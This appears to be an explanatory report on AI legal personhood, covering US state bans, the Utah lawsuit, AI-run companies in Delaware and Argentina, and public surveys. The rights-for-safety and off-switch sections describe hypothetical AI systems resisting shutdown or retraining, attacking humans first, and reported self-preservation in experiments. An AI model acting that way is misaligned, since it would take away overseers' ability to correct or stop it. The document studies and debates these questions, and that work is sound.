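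Air Canada lost its case without any statute denying AI systems legal personhood, so such a ban would mostly protect against a defence that courts already reject. It would stop a future court from accepting that defence, but it would not make claims easier to win, because victims would still have to prove carelessness or a defective product. A legislature mainly concerned about victims would help them more by changing those rules, as the EU has.

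Another reason for these bills is that some legislators oppose legal rights for animals and nature, a concern that has little to do with AI. Tammy Nichols, who introduced the Idaho bill, warned other legislators about an orangutan with legal rights, a tree that owned itself and a brothel staffed by robots. Utah's sponsor, Walt Brooks, mentioned the New York litigation over Happy the elephant, although the court had rejected her claim two years earlier. In November 2024 voters in Everett, Washington, approved a ballot initiative that gave legal rights to the Snohomish River. Three months later a state representative, Hunter Abell, introduced a bill against such rights, which he described as a response to "a radical, anti-development agenda". His bill also covered AI systems and the weather.

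In Utah, the argument over legal personhood was about nature rather than AI. Campaigners told a legislative committee that personhood might help get more water to the shrinking Great Salt Lake. Norm Thurston, a legislator quoted in KSL's *Utah passes new bill to define personhood amid environmentalist pushback*, replied that it would create "a whole morass of problems". He may have been right, given what happened with the Ganges.

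Some supporters also exaggerated how far courts had gone. The Idaho Freedom Foundation, a conservative policy group, warned that a federal magistrate judge had recognised the descendants of Pablo Escobar's hippos as "interested persons" with legal rights. The phrase comes from a statute that lets people involved in foreign lawsuits collect evidence in the United States. The judge's order allowed lawyers to question two experts for a case in Colombia but gave the hippos no wider rights under American law.

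The third reason is the belief that humans are unique. Rost reports that the Ohio sponsor was asked how he could be sure AI would never have inner experience. He answered "imago dei", Latin for the image of God, in which he believes only humans are made. Supporters can also make a secular argument. Humanize's *Utah Outlaws Nature Rights* (2024) claims that giving rights to nature would devalue human rights, much as inflation devalues money. It treats companies separately because they are associations of human beings. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the laws are inconsistent, although it would be harder to apply to a company run entirely by software.

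Liebman, who teaches animal law at the University of San Francisco, regards the Idaho and Utah statutes as a backlash against movements for the rights of animals and nature. He argues that their sponsors shared a conservative political and religious outlook, created a moral panic with dubious examples and misrepresented what those movements wanted. He expects more such laws as the movements continue. His account fits Idaho, Utah and Washington well, but it fits Oklahoma less well because the sponsor there worried that companies would escape liability. It also doesn't fully explain the inclusion of AI, since no AI system had won any rights to react against, and legislators included AI largely because they were already listing other nonhuman entities.

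Liebman also argues that the statutes conflict with the leading theories of legal personhood, which do not require a person to be human. Brooks said his bill identifies personhood with "a human being, and that's it", which is plainly wrong, since the law leaves companies alone. But the statute itself conflicts much less with the theories. The singularist view, for example, lets a legislature give an entity no rights or duties at all. Liebman's argument is stronger as a criticism of the sponsors' reasons than as proof of a legal error.

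### The suit against Utah

In January 2025 the Nonhuman Rights Project, which had sued over Happy, asked a court in Salt Lake City to strike down Utah's law. A local lawyer, Joel Ban, joined the suit. The group's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* calls the law "nothing more than a legislative attempt to mandate legal conclusions". Utah's constitution bars the legislature from exercising powers that belong to the courts. The group argued that judges had recognised new rights for centuries and had even treated ships as persons for some purposes. It said legislators in 2024 had therefore decided cases that judges might not hear for decades, in circumstances nobody could foresee.

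The group also argued that the law bound future legislatures and so broke the Utah constitution's ban on irrevocable grants of privilege. Its other main argument relied on the constitution's guarantee of a remedy to people who suffer certain injuries. Utah lets owners set up trusts for their pets, and the group argued that only a legal person can be the beneficiary of a trust. If so, the new law had made these trusts impossible to enforce.

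In March 2025 the state asked the judge to dismiss the case. The Office of the Utah Attorney General's *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss and Memorandum in Support Thereof* starts with standing, the requirement that a plaintiff have a real stake in the dispute. The group relied on an exception for matters of great public importance, but the legislature had just voted to abolish that exception, effective in May. The state added that someone involved in a dispute over a pet trust would be a better plaintiff.

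On the main issue, the state quoted a 2019 ruling in which Utah's Supreme Court accepted that the legislature may adapt or reverse the court's common-law decisions. The state also denied that the law was "set in stone", because any later legislature could amend or repeal it. To show that the law was valid in at least some cases, the state suggested that Utah could surely refuse to let an ant marry an aardvark.

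The Nonhuman Rights Project replied in April that it was not asking the judge to give rights to any animal, according to Davis in *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B. 249 lawsuit to proceed*. Its *Plaintiffs' Memorandum Opposing Motion Authorized by Rule 12(b)* (2025) concedes that Utah's courts might never recognise a nonhuman person of this kind, but maintains that forbidding them to do so is different. The Regulatory Review described the case as still pending in 2026.

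The state has the better argument on the common law. Legislatures often replace judge-made rules, and a general rule about who can hold rights does not decide a particular lawsuit. If the group were right, New York's statute on using people's pictures might also have been open to challenge, because it settled a question that judges could otherwise have reconsidered. The pet-trust argument is ingenious but depends on the singularist view. On the cluster view, having a trust fund never made a cat a person, so the new law did not take that status away.

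The law has a drafting fault. It names the legislature among the bodies that may not grant personhood, but the state's lawyers accept that a later legislature could still do so, which leaves those words with little or no legal force. A court could also recognise a right for an AI system under the state or federal constitution, because an ordinary statute cannot override either. This is unlikely, although judges have extended constitutional rights to companies.

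### Do these laws close the question for good?

Rost objects that every law denying AI systems personhood settles the question permanently, with no expiry date, scientific review or distinction between present and future systems. As a statement of law, this is wrong, for the reason Utah gave in court. The laws mainly prevent gradual change. While one is in force, judges cannot extend common-law rights to AI systems step by step, and neither can cities or agencies, but the legislature can still grant rights.

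Rost's claim is more plausible as a prediction. Congress could have raised the two-cent royalty on recorded music at any time but left it unchanged for almost seventy years. Old statutes tend to survive unless an organised group wants them changed. Alabama's legislators protected IVF providers within three weeks because patients were protesting at the capitol. AI systems cannot vote, and legislators would be suspicious of an AI company that lobbied for them. Supporters of AI rights would have to persuade a majority to repeal a ban, whereas without a ban they might only have to persuade a judge.

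Rost also fears that public bodies will treat the scientific question as settled. He compares the bills to the Dickey Amendment of 1996, which barred the main American public health agency from using certain funds to promote gun control. Funding for research on gun violence fell by 96 per cent, although the amendment did not forbid such research. The comparison is weak, as Rost partly admits. Congress had also cut the agency's budget by the amount the agency had been spending on this research, whereas the AI bills do not affect anyone's funding. Much of the research on AI consciousness also takes place in universities and companies that do not depend on state legislatures.

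Rost accepts that no present AI system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. But he cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 per cent chance that some AI system would have inner experience within ten years. These estimates are guesses about something nobody knows how to measure, so they are poor grounds for giving AI systems rights now, but better grounds for making sure that legislators look at the question again.

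He proposes two ways of doing this. One is a sunset clause, under which a ban would expire after ten years unless the legislature renewed it. Companies would remain just as responsible for their products in the meantime. The usual objection is that legislators renew such laws out of habit. Congress repeatedly renewed the temporary surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, although it let some of them lapse in 2020. Legislators might also forget to renew a ban, but that would do little harm, because no American court has recognised an AI system as a person even where no ban exists.

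Rost also proposes a mandatory review if a body such as the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, found that the understanding of AI minds had materially changed. He cites Britain's Animal Sentience Committee as a precedent. Such a review would respond to new evidence, but someone would have to decide what counts as a material change, and researchers do not agree on what would show that an AI system has feelings. A fixed expiry date avoids that problem, so the sunset clause is more practical. A legislature could combine the two by asking for a scientific report a year before the ban is due to expire.

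## The routes by which AI systems might gain rights

A ban on AI personhood matters only if somebody might otherwise grant it. Some people would give AI systems rights for the systems' own sake, while others think limited rights would make humans safer or help business.

The proposals also differ in which rights they would grant. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, distinguishes "thin" personhood from "thick". Thin personhood is mainly the ability to own property, make contracts and sue. Thick personhood adds political rights such as voting and free speech. The institute counts companies as thin persons, but in the United States they also have some political rights, since the Supreme Court lets them spend money on political advertising.

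### Court rulings, one dispute at a time

Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, described in 2024 how American courts might come to decide whether AI systems have rights. According to Novelli and colleagues' summary of her essay, the first rulings would come from trial courts, where judges can hear evidence about what a particular system does. Early disputes would probably concern liability, intellectual property or consumer protection. Some trial judges might give a system a limited status, and appeal courts, which are likely to be more cautious, would then settle the law. Forrest suggests lawyers could rely on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, which has helped groups that once lacked rights.

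The main advantage of deciding cases in court is that a judge can settle one dispute without ruling on AI systems in general. If a man left money to his companion robot, for example, a judge could treat the gift like a trust for a pet and leave open whether the robot was a person. Alexander, Simon and Pinard expect people to try to marry such robots, leave them inheritances or emancipate them (*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, 2025). They argue that if the law keeps treating every advanced system as an object, judges will give strained and conflicting rulings.

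They also argue that the law creates companies as legal persons but merely recognises human beings as persons, because of facts about them. If some future AI system were a person in the way humans are, a court would seem a natural place to recognise it, since judges routinely find facts. But someone would still have to choose which facts matter. Happy, an elephant, lost her case even though hardly anyone disputed what elephants can do.

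Another weakness of the constitutional argument is that companies gained the protection of the Fourteenth Amendment after legislatures had made them legal persons, whereas an AI system would need the constitutional right before it had any legal status. Banteka's figures show that judges usually look for a statute before they treat an artificial entity as a person. In Idaho and Utah, the nonpersonhood statutes that Liebman studies bar state courts from doing so.

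Some opponents of AI personhood expect legal reasoning to lead to it. The Institute for Family Studies, which wants the law to treat AI systems as tools, thinks lawyers could build a plausible case by analogy with the rights of companies.

Judges might also protect what an AI system produces without giving the system any rights. Character Technologies, defending its chatbot in Florida, argued that users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Schneier, 2026) reports that OpenAI also pleaded the First Amendment after the parents of a sixteen-year-old sued over his suicide. In the same filing, OpenAI said it offered ChatGPT "as is", with no promise of accuracy. If a court accepted the free-speech defence, the right would belong to the users, but the developer would gain most from it.

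### Acceptance in practice, then a statute

Novelli and colleagues doubt that courts will act on AI rights before a legislature does, except for AI systems that have long exercised rights in practice, as companies did before the law fully recognised them. English history gives the comparison some support, since large partnerships with transferable shares were trading before Parliament required them to register in 1844.

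An AI system could exercise rights it does not itself have if a person or company let it use theirs, for example to negotiate contracts or manage an account in their name. If millions of people did this, legislators might want clearer rules about who was bound by the systems' actions.

But successful practice could also show that personhood is unnecessary, as Chesterman thinks it is for business. He thinks most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, but that none has to and none should for now. He would prefer rules that require developers to keep their code traceable, supervise their systems strictly and set money aside for possible harm.

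A government may also grant personhood purely for show. In 2017 Saudi Arabia announced that it had granted citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot made by Hanson Robotics. Novelli and colleagues call this the only formal grant of personhood to an AI system and note that it had no concrete effect on anyone's rights.

They also find that academics discuss giving AI a broad set of rights and duties when it is selling well, but turn to narrow protections like those for animals when progress disappoints. If legislators follow the same pattern, they are most likely to grant broad rights when enthusiasm is highest, which is a poor time to judge what the systems need.

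### Companies run by software

In a series of articles beginning in 2014, the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that an AI system might be able to use a legal person that already exists. His argument relied on the limited liability company, or LLC, an American type of company whose owners, called members, can write most of its internal rules in a private agreement.

Suppose a woman forms an LLC as its only member, signs an agreement that the company will do whatever a certain program decides, and then resigns. On Bayern's reading, the company could continue without any members. The program would not be a legal person, but it would control the company, which is one and could own property, make contracts and sue.

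One objection is that American statutes commonly dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a fixed period, often ninety days. Bayern answered that the company's own agreement can override that rule under the model statute many states have followed. His critics think a court would reject a reading that produced a result no legislator had intended. A judge who took Holmes's approach to the stolen aeroplane would probably agree with them, since the drafters of these statutes had people in mind, but one who followed the majority in the Alabama embryo case might not.

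Officials and lawyers still disagree about whether current law lets an AI system start or run a company. A 2023 article in *Science*, cited in The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*, argued that nothing in several states' laws clearly stops an AI system from running one. Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told the state's AI commission that an AI system probably could not start an LLC because the process involves "human touches", Government Technology reported.

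The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy objected in *Human Indignity* (2018) that Bayern's method requires no intelligence, since a few lines of code or a random number generator could control the company just as well. He feared that legislatures might later grant AI systems equal rights because some already had them through companies. But his objection also shows that this kind of personhood implies little about how a system should be treated, since nobody would conclude that a random number generator deserved better treatment because it ran a company.

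Delaware is considering a form of company designed for AI agents. The state matters because 68 per cent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American firms, were incorporated there in 2022. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill from June, would create the "artificial intelligence company". An AI agent would manage the company, which would need no directors or employees, according to *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), an article by the Canadian law firm Fasken.

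Delaware's draft act would require the company to have a member, either a person or another company, to supply its capital, so it would not go as far as Bayern. The member would not be liable for the company's debts unless the member left the company short of capital or used it for fraud or deliberate lawbreaking. A committee of officials would choose which companies could join a trial. The act would expire after 36 months unless legislators extended it, which gives it a fixed review date that the bans on AI personhood lack. To pass, the draft needs votes from three-fifths of all members in each house. The legislature returns in January 2027.

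Argentina's government has proposed something closer to Bayern's idea. According to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026), President Javier Milei sent Congress a bill to create a "non-human corporation", which AI agents could own and operate without human shareholders. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that there would be nobody to hold accountable, since a machine does not fear prison. Milei replied that legal personhood would make AI agents easier to govern, because the authorities could fine such a company, seize its assets or dissolve it.

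Supporters of Delaware's plan make a similar argument. Patibanda-Sanchez and John Nay, whose company builds legal rules into AI systems, wrote in Fortune (2026) that the new form would create "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". However, victims of an AI agent can already sue whoever put it to work, and the new form would prevent this in most cases. James Comer, chair of the US House Oversight Committee, told Delaware's governor that the plan could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts, according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. The law professor David Hoffman called the plan "a solution in search of a problem", according to WHYY's *Legal experts question who's liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea*.

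Ordinary companies also shield their owners, so the objection is weak for an AI agent that sells greetings cards. It is much stronger for an agent that has a million dollars in its account but could do a billion dollars of damage. How well the draft would protect victims depends on how much capital officials require.

### Contract and property rights as a safety measure

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AI systems rights as a way to protect people. They consider the possibility that companies may build systems of human-level ability whose goals conflict with ours. Humans would then have reason to switch a system off or retrain it, and the system would have reason to stop them first. Each side might attack because it expected the other to. A system the law treats as property has little to lose from this conflict, because it owns nothing and no one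 is legally bound to keep a promise to it.

One proposal for preventing conflict between humans and AI systems is to let the systems make contracts, hold property and sue, as Peter Salib explains in AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), a podcast interview. Both sides could then profit from trade, and an attack would end it. Suppose an attack would bring a system a one-time gain of 100, while trade would bring it 15 a year. A system that expected trade to last five years would gain more by attacking, but one that expected it to last seven years or longer would gain more by trading.

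Salib and Goldstein think a right to trade is more credible than a bare promise not to harm AI systems, because humans would lose money by violating that right. Humans would gain nothing by keeping the bare promise, so a system would have little reason to believe it.

The argument depends on humans having something to sell. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as each concentrates on what it does relatively well, but the weaker party may not earn enough to live on. If a system could make better use of the land and electricity that people need, it might prefer those resources to anything people could offer. The peace would then fail when the system was strongest, and by then it might also have used its property rights to buy computing power and hire human helpers.

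Developers are the organised group best placed to campaign for this proposal, but they are unlikely to do so. A company that spends billions of dollars training a system expects to keep what the system earns, and would make less if the system could keep its own wages. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether to treat a thousand copies of one system as one contracting party or a thousand.

### What developers already do

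AI systems have some protections that no law requires. In August 2025 Anthropic let its Claude Opus 4 model end conversations that it deemed "distressing", according to The Hans India's *AI Rights Debate*. The company meant this for rare cases of persistent abuse, after attempts to change the subject had failed. Users could start a new conversation at once. Later that year it promised to preserve its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, and to interview a model before retiring it. *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness* (Naaman and Pasquale, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Anthropic had also banned abusive behaviour towards its models.

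These measures are protections, not rights, because no model can enforce them and Anthropic can withdraw them at any time. The best justification for them is that they take few resources and are easy to reverse if the models turn out to feel nothing. Private rules have also helped lead to laws before. The Stationers' Company ran its register of copies for about 150 years before Parliament passed the Statute of Anne, and large websites banned publishing intimate images without consent ten years before Congress did.

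In both of those cases, however, people lobbied for the law because they were losing money or had suffered harm. Nobody has a similar reason to lobby for chatbots. A company's policy may therefore never become law, and other developers have no obligation to copy it.

Naaman and Pasquale, who both teach at Cornell Tech, see such measures as dangerous. They regard the debate about AI consciousness as a proxy for a larger argument about giving AI legal and moral protection. They also doubt that science can settle whether an AI system experiences anything, because people would still have to interpret the results of any test. This is a good reason not to treat a test score as proof, but it does not show that an easy precaution is wrong, since people often take precautions against harms they cannot confirm.

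The developer's conflict of interest is a more practical worry. Anthropic decides how its models talk about themselves, and users who believe a chatbot has feelings may become more attached to it. An outside check on the evidence behind welfare measures would reduce the problem.

### The case for giving AI systems no rights

In *The Rights Monster* (2026), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, the president of the Future of Life Institute, oppose almost every right proposed for AI systems. They consider separately whether AI systems deserve personhood, as humans do, and whether granting it would be useful, as it is for companies.

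On what AI systems deserve, they argue that a person must have a single, lasting consciousness that can feel good or bad. They think present neural networks are unlikely to be conscious because of how engineers build them. Even a conscious system might lack this kind of consciousness, since the leading systems increasingly work as swarms of copies, with no single lasting individual to hold the rights.

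Critics fear that granting AI systems any right, even a useful one, would lead to more. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, argues, for example, that if AI systems could vote, anyone able to copy one could create enough voters to outnumber the human population. He also argues that a system in charge of a company could use the rights that companies have gained over centuries, including the right to spend money on elections. Unlike a company or a river, an AI system could also argue eloquently for more rights.

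The voting example is less worrying than it looks, because companies have been legal persons for centuries without getting the vote. The point about company rights is stronger, given how far American judges have extended those rights.

Hoel and Aguirre recommend that a human control every AI system, that the authorities register these systems, and that courts be able to read the reasons for their decisions. They also want engineers to choose designs with as little capacity for consciousness as possible, so that refusing rights would not be cruel. This last recommendation is the hardest to carry out, because researchers do not agree on which designs those are. If engineers choose wrongly, a ban on rights would leave beings that can suffer with no legal protection.

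In *Humanlike*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that some possible AI systems would deserve the same kind of rights as humans, and that people will build systems that might deserve them in the next five to thirty years. But he wants developers to minimize the number of systems they build whose moral standing reasonable people could dispute.

Other opponents care less about consciousness than about power. In *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (2024), Abeba Birhane, Jelle van Dijk and Pasquale compare robot rights to the rights of companies, which they think have weakened workers, consumers and voters. They also think talk of robots with feelings distracts from the people whom AI systems already harm. The comparison fits Delaware's plan well, but it fits a rule against cruelty less well because such a rule need not protect any company from a lawsuit.

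### Could a system with rights still be switched off?

Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, has compared giving AI systems rights to granting citizenship to hostile extraterrestrials. He told an interviewer that some advanced models already show signs of self-preservation in experiments, and that giving them rights would mean "we're not allowed to shut them down".

Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, reply that he has overlooked how the law limits rights. Governments can quarantine people who carry a dangerous disease, commit some patients to hospital against their will, and detain suspects before trial. These people keep their rights, including the right to have the decision reviewed. A court could treat the suspension of a dangerous AI system in the same way.

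Alexander and Simon's argument relies on the difference between an off-switch and a kill-switch. An off-switch pauses a system and saves its memory and the numbers that make up its trained network, so that someone can restart it later. A kill-switch destroys it. They think that American law could require an off-switch in every system that had a right to go on existing, with regular safety reviews, but that permanent deletion would be much harder to justify. The question of whether deletion is justified arises only if the law treats AI systems as persons in the way it treats humans. Companies are legal persons too, but a state can already dissolve them, which works as a kill-switch.

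They add that rights might make a shutdown easier, because a system that expects a fair review and a possible restart may cooperate, whereas one that expects deletion has a reason to resist. They do not want rights for today's chatbots, and they describe their proposal as a "plan B" in case a ban on building more advanced systems fails.

The quarantine argument answers Bengio's claim that rights would forbid a shutdown, but it is less reassuring about timing. If a system were copying itself across the internet, the authorities would have to suspend it before holding a hearing, and a statute would need to explicitly allow this. Quarantine also normally ends when the patient recovers, whereas a system that never became safe would stay switched off indefinitely. If it saw little difference between that and deletion, it would have as much reason to resist as before.

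### What specialists and the public expect

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports forecasts collected from 67 people in February and March 2025. The group included 18 researchers on "digital minds", meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience, and 18 specialists in AI research or policy. Most of the rest were professional forecasters, philosophers and other academics. The median estimates were a 20 per cent chance that someone would create a digital mind by 2030 and a 50 per cent chance by 2050.

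Caviola and Saad then told the participants to assume that the first digital mind was a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median forecasts were that ten years after its creation, 50 per cent of citizens would favour protecting digital minds from harm and 30 per cent would favour giving them civil rights. Participants disagreed about whether such rights would become a major political issue in that decade.

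Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. The two forecasts also concern public opinion, not law. Half the population could favour a protection for years without it becoming law, if few of them cared enough to base their vote on it.

Surveys of the public show a similar gap between protection and rights. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) describes an online experiment in which 1,270 people gave their views on eleven possible rights for future AI systems and robots, such as the right to sue and the right to choose an occupation. Participants opposed most of these rights but supported a right against cruel treatment. They became more favourable after reading that some non-human entities already have rights, so the way a survey introduces the subject can change its result.

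In 2021 Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter published a survey of 1,061 American adults. About a third said that, in at least some cases, they would grant personhood, or the right to bring a lawsuit, to AI that could feel pleasure and pain. That was the lowest figure for any of the nine groups in the survey, which included companies, animals and people not yet born. Liberals were more favourable to the idea than conservatives.

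A later American survey found slightly more support. In 2023, 38 per cent of adults favoured legal rights for a sentient AI system, according to the Sentience Institute, a research organisation cited in tportal's *AI pokazuje znakove samoodržanja*. In the same survey, 69 per cent supported a ban on creating sentient AI, so some respondents evidently held both views.

These surveys covered AI that can feel, or future AI systems. They do not show how many people would support rights for the chatbots they use now, or what people would do if they could not tell whether a chatbot had feelings.

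Researchers who interviewed 29 specialists between February and April 2026 found little support for a public campaign. The specialists generally preferred to build institutions quietly and gradually, and many feared that loud advocacy would backfire. Almost all opposed legislating about digital minds now, although some with mixed views favoured narrow legal measures. They agreed that present AI systems should not have rights, but all 27 who discussed the American bills against AI personhood had concerns about them. Some thought the bans might be premature, and others objected to legislators voting on a scientific question, but many doubted that the bills would make much difference.
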